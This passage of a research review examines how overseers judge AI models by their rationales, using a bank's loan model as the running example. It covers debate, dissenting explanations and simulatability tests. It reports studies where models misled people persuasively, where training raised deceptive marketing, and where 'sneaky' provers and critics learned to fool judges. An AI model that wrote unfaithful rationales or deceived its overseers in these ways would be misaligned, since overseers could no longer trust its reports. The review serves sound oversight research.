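| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two studies, the models were about equally persuasive when arguing for and against the theories. However, arguments against the theories produced more very large changes. In the first study, 16% of people who heard them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour.

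The ratings are more worrying for anyone who selects models by the reasons they give. In the first study, people rated the strength of the arguments for conspiracy theories at 4.11 out of 5 and the arguments against them at 3.84. They also said they had learned more from the model that promoted the theory. An overseer who relied on such ratings would pick the model that misled people. But everyone had chosen a theory they found partly credible, so the model that argued against it also disagreed with them more. A pooled comparison in the paper across all four studies favours the models that argued against the theories, so this pattern may not be general.

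The instruction to argue accurately cut the share of clearly false claims in favour of the theories from 22.8% to 5.9%. It also made the model much worse at promoting the theories, but left it about as good at debunking them. In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so and often argued against the theory instead. Even when it did promote the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's.

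A model could make people more likely to believe a false theory using mostly accurate claims, by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out context. So checking the accuracy of each sentence in a rationale is not enough. A loan model could correctly report that Boris has two credit cards and changed jobs last year, but leave out that he has never missed a payment.

In the final study, GPT-5.2 behaved differently from the other three models. When the researchers told it to promote a conspiracy theory, it complied only 21.4% of the time, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. This suggests that developers can design models to give truth an advantage. A buyer who judged the models by how well they argued for any given position would have ranked GPT-5.2 last.

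Results were somewhat better in the experiment where models argued about reasoning questions, since at first they persuaded people more often when they defended the true answer. People can partly check a reasoning problem, but few can verify a claim about a secret government programme during a chat. True answers are probably more persuasive the more readers can check the reasons, which is also why researchers have tried having models debate each other in front of a judge.

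### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how models change when they learn from an audience's choices. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, picked the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning versions. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

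Training made the messages modestly more successful, with the trained models beating their original versions between 50.1% and 57.5% of the time. GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of harmful content, such as product claims that contradicted the description. El and Zou report that harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and content type. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training.

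Many of the percentages sound more dramatic than the underlying rates. Qwen's misrepresentation of products rose by 57%, but only from 0.91% to 1.43% of pitches, or about five more per thousand. The largest effect was on Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%.

The abstract also mismatches some results. It links a 6.3% increase in sales to a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the results these figures come from two different training methods. For elections, it combines one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation and populism.

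El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar details instead of life stories. Training again made messages more successful, but its effect on harmful content was much less consistent. The table shows the average relative change.

| Harmful content | Audience with life stories | Audience with demographic details |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | +29.1% | +18.0% |
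| Populism in campaign messages | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Disinformation in posts | +71.1% | +9.2% |

Only misrepresentation and populism clearly increased with both audiences. The 9.2% rise in disinformation in posts came entirely from one of the four trained models; the other three produced less of it than before. Success with an audience therefore doesn't always require more falsehood. It seems to depend on what the audience likes and which falsehoods go unchallenged.

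Real people also preferred the trained model's writing, at least for sales. El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions by Llama, and the participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which is very unlikely to be chance. The participants weren't spending money and couldn't try the product. El and Zou point out that training on real customers might produce less misrepresentation, because customers can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims. For example, a customer who finds out that a supposedly silicone watch case is made of something else can return it and leave a bad review. Boris has no comparable way to find out that the bank's model invented its reason for refusing him.

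## Showing overseers opposing arguments and ways to check

Boris can't test the reason the bank gives him, but the bank's overseer can ask for more than one account of his case. Some protocols keep the model's rationale and add an argument for the opposite answer. Others make the overseer commit to an answer first, or supply evidence for checking the model's answer. In most experiments, these protocols led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but often fewer right ones too. A protocol that improves decisions when the model is unreliable can therefore make them worse when it is reliable.

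### A second model that disagrees

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, asked 178 people to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone saw the same model's predictions, eight of which were wrong. Some people saw only the predictions, and others also saw highlighted words that supported them. Another group saw those words and a *dissenting explanation*, which was a second model's opposite prediction with the words that supported it. The rest saw one model's evidence on both sides.

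People who saw the dissent accepted wrong predictions less often than people who saw only supporting words (p < 0.001). They also did so less often than people who saw one model's evidence on both sides (p = 0.009), so the extra reading alone doesn't explain the effect. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

If accuracy really stayed the same, people must also have rejected more right predictions. With twelve right predictions and eight wrong ones, every three-point drop in the false acceptance rate would come with a two-point drop in acceptance of right answers. Another 45 people, who judged the reviews without seeing any predictions, got 61% right and agreed with the model about as little as the people who saw the dissent. Many participants may therefore have relied on their own judgement when the two models disagreed. That does little harm when the model is right about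 only 60% of the reviews, as it was here, but people would lose the benefit of a model that is usually right.

Disagreement between models can help overseers find mistakes. In a separate test on 320 reviews, the first model made 38 mistakes (12%). An ordinary second model disagreed with it on about 28 reviews, and the reported figures imply that the first model was wrong on about 15 of those. A bank with two loan models could therefore send cases where they disagree to its most experienced officers, though it would still miss every mistake that both models make.

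Reingold and colleagues also show how to produce a dissent for almost any review, by adding that review to a model's training data with the opposite label. With 320 training reviews, this worked 91% of the time, and the resulting models were still 84% accurate. But if every decision comes with a dissent, the overseer can't use disagreement to find the doubtful ones.

### One model arguing for both answers

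A single language model can also supply both arguments. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people check 20 claims each, half of them true. Some people read an explanation in which ChatGPT judged the claim true or false, correctly 78% of the time. Others read two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one defending the claim and one attacking it, which the researchers call *contrastive explanations*.

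The table shows how often people reached the same verdict as ChatGPT's single explanation, whether or not they had seen it. The values of d′ and c follow from these rates.

| Shown with the claim | Same verdict when ChatGPT was right | Same verdict when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 44% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
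| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

Showing people arguments on both sides instead of the single explanation cut their agreement with ChatGPT's wrong verdicts by 21 points and with its right verdicts by 14. Their sensitivity to whether a verdict was right hardly changed. They mainly became less willing to agree with ChatGPT, much as in Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam problems.

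By these figures, the two-sided version leads to more correct judgements only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. At ChatGPT's accuracy of 78%, it is worth using if accepting a wrong verdict is at least 2.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one. A bank might well weigh a bad loan that heavily. But each group had only 16 people, so these thresholds are rough, and the differences in d′ among the four kinds of help could easily be due to chance.

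ChatGPT could often defend the wrong side convincingly. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers by number of wins. The explanation for the claim repeated this, while the one against it correctly ranked him fifth, and some readers believed the wrong one. In about a quarter of the written comments, people said that both explanations supported the same answer. This made the decision easy, but a better debater would keep arguing its assigned side.

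Wikipedia passages, with no argument from ChatGPT, worked about as well as the two-sided explanations. However, people needed 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages, compared with one minute with the single explanation.

Showing people arguments for both answers had a similar effect when they could also question the model. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They told participants that the model was right most of the time, and it was right on three of each person's four questions. Half of them read arguments for both answers before they talked to the model.

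Those who read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were right more often when the model was wrong (p < .001 in an exploratory analysis). Overall, 73% of their answers were right, compared with 69% for the others, but the improvement from talking to the model did not differ significantly between the groups. Neither group beat the 75% accuracy of always agreeing with the model. People who had read both arguments also gave somewhat less accurate probabilities for their answers.

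### Why debate might favour the truth

In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers, usually over several rounds, and a judge chooses between them. The idea dates from 2018 and rests on the hope that it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. Experiments usually compare debate with a single adviser that argues for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong answer in the other half. People's accuracy then depends on the two acceptance rates, H and F:

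accuracy with one adviser = 50% + (H − F) / 2

A more persuasive adviser tends to raise both H and F. If people accept everything it says, their accuracy is 50%.

When two copies of the same model debate, they are equally persuasive in general, so the verdict depends on how much easier it is to argue for the true answer. With no such advantage, 50% of verdicts are right. An advantage of 200 Elo points raises this to 76%, and 350 points raises it to 88%. Making both debaters more persuasive therefore improves verdicts only if it increases this advantage. This could happen in Boris's case if a better debater is more likely to find the bank statements showing that he has never missed a payment. But if the judge can't check anything, a better debater on the wrong side might invent more convincing bank statements.

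In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges couldn't. Software marked quotations as verified if they matched the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write several versions of each argument and had another model pick the most convincing one.

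Selecting the most persuasive text made AI judges' verdicts more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. Debaters on both sides became more persuasive, but those defending the right answer gained more. Selecting for persuasiveness therefore need not be harmful if an equally capable opponent gets to reply.

Human judges got 88% of the questions right with debate, 78% with one adviser and 60% with no help. The researchers capped transcripts at 900 words for both debate and the single adviser, so debate did not simply give people more to read. In earlier data, people who could read the story got about 89% right. Khan and colleagues used easier questions from the same set, so the true ceiling is probably higher. The human experiment did not vary how persuasive the debaters were, so the evidence that persuasion itself helps comes only from AI judges.

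### Newer debates with human judges

Khan and colleagues' setup favoured debate, because the judges knew nothing about the story and could trust the quotations. Two newer studies used factual claims that people already had opinions about. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and questions about scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft.

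| Study | Debate: accuracy without help, then with it | One adviser: accuracy without help, then with it |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60%, 88% | 60%, 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3%, 57.6% | 51.3%, 48.8% |

In both newer studies, debate helped but a single adviser didn't. Carro and colleagues gave the two protocols to different people, and the debate group's initial accuracy was, by chance, well below 50%, so part of its gain might just be a return towards average. But the way people changed their answers suggests a real effect. After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while only four of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one. After hearing one adviser, people abandoned right and wrong answers about equally often (18 of 41 and 16 of 39). Still, the final accuracies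 differ by only nine points, with a standard error of about eight.

The single adviser also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, although their accuracy didn't improve. Debate raised average confidence from 58 to 68.

People accepted 84% of right advice and 63% of wrong advice (d′ = 0.67), as calculated from the results Rahman and colleagues report. In debates, they chose the right side 70% of the time and the wrong side 30%. Debate roughly halved the acceptance of wrong answers, but it also cut the acceptance of right ones by 14 points.

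People with a d′ of 0.67 should choose correctly 68% of the time if they see both sides together and lean towards neither, which is close to the 70% they achieved in the debates. Debate may therefore have helped mostly by removing people's readiness to agree, and only a little through the debaters' rebuttals. This calculation makes the usual assumption of bell curves of equal width, and it ignores the judges' own opinions.

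Comparing debate with an adviser that is wrong half the time makes debate look better than comparing it with most real models would. If people accepted right and wrong advice from a model that is right 90% of the time at the same rates as they did from this adviser, they would be correct 79% of the time, compared with 70% with debate. Under the same assumption, a model that is right about 70% of the time would match debate. In practice, people might trust a better model more, and its rare mistakes might be harder to notice.

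Some earlier results were less favourable, so a bank should also limit what it expects from debate. Experiments in 2022 found that debates of one or two turns, with arguments written by people, did not significantly help judges answer hard reading questions. In 2023, a longer format helped when people debated but not when GPT-4 did. Recchia and colleagues' arguments for both answers, which resemble a one-turn debate, did not improve overall accuracy either. Debate may work only if the debaters are good enough to find the decisive evidence and have enough rounds to attack each other's claims.

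Debate may also need an opponent that knows something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with a single adviser for weaker AI judges. Carro and colleagues summarise it as finding that debate helps only when the debaters can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. In their own tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall wasn't statistically significant. Replacing human judges with cheaper models could therefore remove the benefit.

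Debate also takes an overseer's time. Rahman and colleagues' tasks took an average of about eleven minutes each. Combining several judges may improve accuracy but multiplies the time needed. When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

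A bank could save effort by acting only on confident verdicts, though it would need another way to decide the remaining cases. In one version of Khan and colleagues' debates, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

### Deciding first, or waiting for the answer

An overseer can also resist a persuasive rationale by forming an opinion before reading it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs in which people had to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, wait for it to appear, or ask for it. People followed wrong recommendations less often with these designs than when they saw the recommendation and its explanation immediately. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

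A wrong adviser can still mislead people who have committed to an answer first. Rahman and colleagues' judges recorded an answer before hearing advice. They gave up a right answer 51% of the time when the adviser argued against it, and switched from a wrong answer 75% of the time when the adviser corrected them. A first answer can also make a mistake harder to correct. When a wrong adviser agreed with a judge's initial mistake, the judge kept it 81% of the time.

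The low ratings are a problem for any company that chooses its protocol by asking users what they like. A loan officer feels the extra effort on every case, but rarely learns which mistakes it prevented. Protocols that reduce over-reliance also make people doubt the model, and people may report that doubt as dissatisfaction. In Reingold and colleagues' study, people trusted the model least and followed its mistakes least often when they saw the dissenting explanation.

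In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found the same mismatch when they compared two kinds of explanation. People judged whether a meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. One kind of explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed photos of similar meals. People noticed more of the AI's mistakes with the photos, but they preferred the lists and trusted them more.

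Preferences also changed with the task. When people only had to predict the AI's decision, they preferred the photos, so the same users could recommend opposite designs depending on which task researchers gave them. The bank would learn more by giving its officers old cases with known outcomes and counting how many right and wrong decisions they accept under each protocol.

### Rationales that readers can check

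Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations often fail to improve decisions because they help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Describing the model's reasoning isn't enough, in their view. A path drawn through a maze is an ideal explanation because anyone can follow it and see whether it reaches the exit. In most tasks, they argue, no explanation makes the answer that easy to verify.

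Several results fit this account. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources improved people's judgement, while explanations mostly made them more willing to agree. ChatGPT-5's explanations helped students with law school admission questions, where they could check each claim against the text. In Si and colleagues' study, people who correctly rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself, which they could see without outside knowledge.

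Khan and colleagues separated the effects of evidence and argument, although only with an AI judge. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote the story, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could argue but not quote. Adding arguments to the quotations therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. In Boris's case, an overseer might do better with the relevant bank statements alone than with the statements and a model's account of what they mean.

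But people who have the chance to check an answer don't always check it well. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people researched GPT-4's answers online, some with GPT-4's guidance on how to do so and some without. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. People who expect a model to be right may look mainly for confirmation. The account also doesn't fully explain Carro and colleagues' results, since their debates helped even though the debaters provided no verified quotations. An opponent may help simply by telling the reader which claim to doubt.

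*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses how a person can verify one model's answer with a series of checks. The method's guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. Suppose false claims pass 30% of checks even when a loan officer does them properly, and the officer makes mistakes in 10% of checks. A false claim then passes one check at most 40% of the time, and three independent checks at most 6.4% of the time. But if each mistake makes a true claim fail, only 73% of true claims pass all three. Repeating checks would also help less if the officer made the same mistake each time.

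A loan officer can compare the income and debts in a rationale with Boris's documents, but nobody can verify on the day of the decision whether he will repay. Even if the figures are correct, the model may not have based its decision on them.

### Training models to write solutions that a checker can verify

Developers can also train a model to make its answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large model, the prover, against a smaller model, the verifier, on grade-school maths problems. The prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted when it played a helpful role, and for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier when it played a "sneaky" one. The wrong solutions served as training examples for the verifier in catching convincing mistakes.

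As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's, although only the small model had taken part in training. The same method therefore also trains a model to mislead people more effectively. The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correct answers alone. The verifier also learned from problems with known answers, which a bank doesn't have when it decides on a new loan.

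In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a Gemini model on harder maths problems. One copy of the model solved the problems, another criticised the solutions, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was right. The solver received a higher reward when the judge accepted its answer, and the critic received one when the judge rejected it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

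Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. It also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more than the two-point gain because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

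The critic could exploit the judge too. Without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer text. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors fully. In a similar experiment the same year, Wells and colleagues found that accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably teaches the players to deceive the judge unless developers restrict them.

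Neither training method rewards faithfulness. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge never saw the solver's private reasoning and ruled only on the final answer. A loan model trained this way could learn to present Boris's finances clearly and correctly while basing its decision on his postcode.

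## Choosing models by tested behaviour instead of by their rationales

A bank's loan model may defend its decisions well in a debate and still be deciding by postcode. The bank can address this more directly by choosing between models based on tests of how often they are right, which changes to an application alter their decisions, and how many of their mistakes its loan officers miss. It would then use rationales mainly for ideas about what to test.

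### Predicting the model's next answer

In a prediction test, the overseer uses each rationale to predict how the model will answer an altered input, rather than judging whether the rationale is convincing. The bank then runs the model on the altered inputs and counts the correct predictions. Researchers call a rationale's usefulness for making such predictions *simulatability*.

Suppose the model refuses Boris with the rationale "Debts exceed 40% of income". The overseer predicts that the model would approve him if he owed half as much, and would still refuse him if he lived in another district. The bank runs the model on both versions. It refuses him with half the debt and approves him in the other district, so both predictions are wrong and the rationale scores zero out of two.

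A rationale can fail this test even if everything in it is true. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said it wasn't.

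On yes-or-no questions like this one, readers predicted GPT-3.5's answers correctly about 77% of the time and GPT-4's 81% to 84% of the time. To check that the test could detect bad explanations, the researchers had a model write an explanation for the answer it had not chosen, and the share of correct predictions fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

They also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. These ratings had almost no correlation with prediction accuracy (0.01 to 0.02), although different people's ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38. Each explanation's accuracy score came from a few altered questions, so noise could hide a modest relationship, but probably not a strong one.

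Readers in this study skipped altered questions that the explanation didn't help them answer. A bank should not allow skipping, because a rationale that never mentions postcode would then not be scored lower when a change of postcode reverses the decision. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, required a prediction for every input. They also had people predict the same outputs before and after seeing explanations. They included equal numbers of right and wrong model outputs so that people couldn't do well by giving the true answer.

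Hase and Bansal had 32 students work with film reviews or income data and rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. A rating of 5 out of 7 instead of 4 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for the reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for the income data. Hase and Bansal stress that they have not shown that ratings are uninformative. On the income data, the method with the highest average rating, LIME, also raised accuracy the most, by 11.3 points. But a combination of several methods got the second-highest rating and raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

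Even with these precautions, people may predict the answer they think is right instead of the model's. In one condition of their prediction experiment, González and colleagues added distractor sentences that cause errors in models but not in people. With plain gradients as explanations, people's predictions matched the correct answer 60% of the time and the strong model's answer 49%. Participants who saw explanations also needed about 15 examples before their predictions improved. A bank should therefore include cases that the model gets wrong, and let its overseers practise first.

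### Newer models and a missing comparison

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Their altered cases were mostly real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, made the predictions, with and without the explanation. To compare models that are easy to predict with models that aren't, the researchers divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

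normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. If predictors are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 86% with one, the normalised gain is 30%. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would hit four men unless it swerved into four women. GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve, and explained that it avoids intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

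An explanation can also improve predictions of a model's behaviour without revealing anything specific to that model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family, such as GPT-5 instead of Claude 4.5. These substitutes still provided about 88% to 95% of the normalised gain, depending on the model family. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that reasoning traces from one Llama model raised the accuracy of predictions about that model by 24.0 points, and about other models by 18.2 points on average. Most of the benefit probably comes from seeing the problem worked through, which helps to predict any competent model. A bank that wants to know how well a model explains itself should therefore subtract the gain that another model's rationale provides.

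Language models may also learn more from explanations than people do. In an earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers. Explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. One person switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one after reading a plausible comparison that had no bearing on what the model did next. Explanations raised accuracy more for the two AI predictors, by an average of about 15 percentage points for the stronger one and 30 for the weaker. Cheap AI predictors are useful for finding misleading rationales, but a bank can't assume that its officers will learn as much from the good ones.

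If the bank can run the altered application, it doesn't need anyone to predict the result. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about its own prediction task. The paper's system finds odd behaviour and edits the prompt to discover the cause. Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a short function in 26 of 30 responses, apparently because the code called two parameters "max" and "min". After the system renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30. An investigation costs about one to two dollars. Since direct tests are better for finding out what the model does, a prediction test is mainly useful when the bank wants to know whether its officers can safely rely on the rationales.

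### Counting right answers before reading reasons

In an outcome-first choice, the bank hides the rationales, gives both models old applications with known outcomes, and ranks the models by how many they get right. It reads the rationales only afterwards, to look for possible causes of the mistakes.

The main cost is the number of checked answers. If the models' accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the number needed to detect the difference at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding it) is approximately:

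N = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here ρ is the correlation between the models' results on the same case. If each model answers a separate sample, ρ is zero, and telling 80% accuracy from 85% takes about 900 checked answers per model. If both answer the same cases and ρ is 0.5, about 450 per model are enough.

| Accuracies | Separate samples, cases per model | Same cases, correlation 0.5 |
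|---|---|---|
| 80% and 85% | 900 | 450 |
| 80% and 82% | 6,000 | 3,000 |

Testing both models on the same cases saves effort because models tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that cases both models get right or both get wrong do not show which is better. In the example with 450 cases, only the better model would be right on about 44 and only the worse one on about 22, so the comparison depends on those 66 cases.

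Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives this formula and applies it to public leaderboards. Testing models on the same questions typically cut the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15. Even so, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in one leaderboard's top ten were too small to meet the 80% standard with 12,032 questions. Kotawala also warns that multiplying the output of some common calculators by 1 − ρ gives only about half the required number of questions.

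A bank may need more cases if they are related, such as several applications from one household. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. Undoing that increase would take about nine times as many questions. Miller also recommends sampling several answers to each question when a model's answers vary between runs, but this can't replace having enough different questions.

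The more models are compared, the more likely it is that one comes out ahead by luck. Ten models make 45 pairs, and a simple correction for 45 comparisons roughly doubles the number of test cases needed. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a single statistical model that accounts for both the multiple comparisons and the fact that every model answers the same questions.

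These numbers are much larger than the handful of outputs people usually see in experiments on model choice. An overseer who reads ten rationales from each model has almost no chance of reliably detecting a five-point difference in accuracy, even if the rationales are excellent.

### When the test has the same flaw as the training data

Accurate scores on a bad test can lead people to choose the wrong model. They would have done so with Ribeiro and colleagues' two text classifiers, whose rationales exposed a flaw that the usual test had missed.

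Loan records have a similar weakness. The bank knows whether people repaid only if it lent to them. If its officers used to refuse most applicants from Boris's district, the records contain few of the people a model would wrongly refuse because of their postcode. Recent applications from other banks might help. The bank could also lend to a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, but this would cost money.

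Rationales can help with this problem if the overseer uses them to decide what to test. A rationale that cites postcode is a good reason to investigate, but a model whose rationale cites income may still have used postcode. After ranking the models, the overseer could read the rationales for cases that only one model got right, list possible bad reasons, and test each by changing the input. The list should also include factors that no rationale mentions, because a rationale may omit the influence the bank is worried about.

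The bank can run such tests without known outcomes, since it only needs to see whether the decision changes, but it needs many pairs of applications. Arcuschin and colleagues detected unmentioned influences that shifted decisions by 3.4 percentage points on average, using between 766 and 2,500 pairs for each. If changing the postcode alters 5% of decisions in one direction or the other, 1,000 pairs are enough to detect a net shift of about two points with 80% power.

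Altered inputs can't reveal a flaw that nobody thinks to test for, so the objection is still partly right. It supports reading the rationales after ranking the models, but not ranking the models by how convincing their rationales are.

### Measuring how many planted mistakes people accept

Loan officers will often see a model's rationales after the bank has chosen it, so the bank also needs to know how often officers accept the model's mistakes. It can mix decisions known to be wrong into an officer's normal work and record the share the officer accepts. That share is the false acceptance rate, F, for that officer and model. Doing the same with decisions known to be right gives H.

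If officers approve a share a of a model's other decisions, and their H and F are the same for those decisions, then:

estimated accuracy = (a − F) / (H − F)

Suppose officers approve 84% of model X's decisions and 80% of model Y's. They approve 92% of X's correct decisions and 65% of its wrong ones, compared with 90% and 40% for Y. These rates give an estimated accuracy of 70% for X and 80% for Y, so X is probably the worse model even though it gets more approvals.

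However, the correction is imprecise. With 100 known mistakes, 100 known right decisions and 450 other decisions per model, the standard errors are about 11 points for X and 6 for Y, so the difference between the models could easily be due to chance. If the bank could check those 450 decisions directly, the standard errors would be about 2 points. Planted mistakes are therefore a poor way to rank models, but they are a good way to test whether officers approve right decisions more often than wrong ones. If F is close to H, officers accept both about equally often, and no correction can recover much about a model's accuracy from their approval.

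The planted mistakes should be ones the model made, with the rationales it wrote for them. Mistakes the bank invents might be easier to spot than real ones, particularly if the model has learned to write convincing arguments. The outcome-first test supplies suitable examples, because a model that is right 80% of the time makes about 90 mistakes in 450 cases. Officers may also become more suspicious if they see many more mistakes than usual, which would make F look too low.

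Experiments on AI advice often use planted mistakes. In their prediction task, for example, Buçinca and colleagues placed errors at the same six positions in a series of 24 questions for every participant. But no study appears to have tested whether discounting approval in this way helps overseers choose better models.

### Giving all rationales the same style

If overseers must compare rationales, the bank could first have them all rewritten to the same length and tone. This removes those differences before anyone sees the rationales, whereas style control on leaderboards adjusts the scores after people have voted. Rewriting should reduce the advantage of long or confident explanations, but it would not correct invented reasons.

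Rewriting may also remove useful information. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a program found the sentence in a passage that most influenced a model's answer. Quoting this sentence in a fixed template improved an AI predictor's accuracy by 10 to 17 points. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the selected evidence as one fluent, concise sentence, the gain was only about 2 points. GPT-4o-mini had instructions not to add anything, so lost detail is a likely explanation, although the study didn't isolate the cause. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a language model may also omit or invent causal claims when it rewrites an explanation.

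A rewriter might also hide a contradiction that would have alerted the reader, or delete a justified doubt. Fixed templates that quote the original therefore seem safer than free rewriting. A bank could check for lost information by running the prediction test with both the original and the restyled rationales. It is still unclear whether a common style helps people choose more accurate models.

### Leaving rationales out of the reward

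A bank's choice will be easier if developers haven't trained the models to write appealing reasons. Rewarding only the answer removes the direct pressure on models to write them, but it doesn't guarantee faithful rationales and may make rationales harder to read.

Developers could also reward rationales that make a model's answers easier to predict. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) gave a model questions with hints and rewarded reasoning traces that let another model predict what it would answer without the hint. After training, the predictor was 35 points better at detecting when a hint had influenced the answer, but its accuracy on more general altered questions rose by only 2 points. The training also didn't carry over to hints that argued against an answer. The model could keep following hints as long as its trace disclosed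 them, so the method doesn't necessarily improve the model's decisions, even though it improves how the model reports them.

This reward is better than approval because the model's own behaviour determines whether a prediction was right, but training can still increase it in unhelpful ways. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on explanations from their prompt-editing experiments. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A bank should therefore keep its altered applications away from developers, so that no model can be trained on them.

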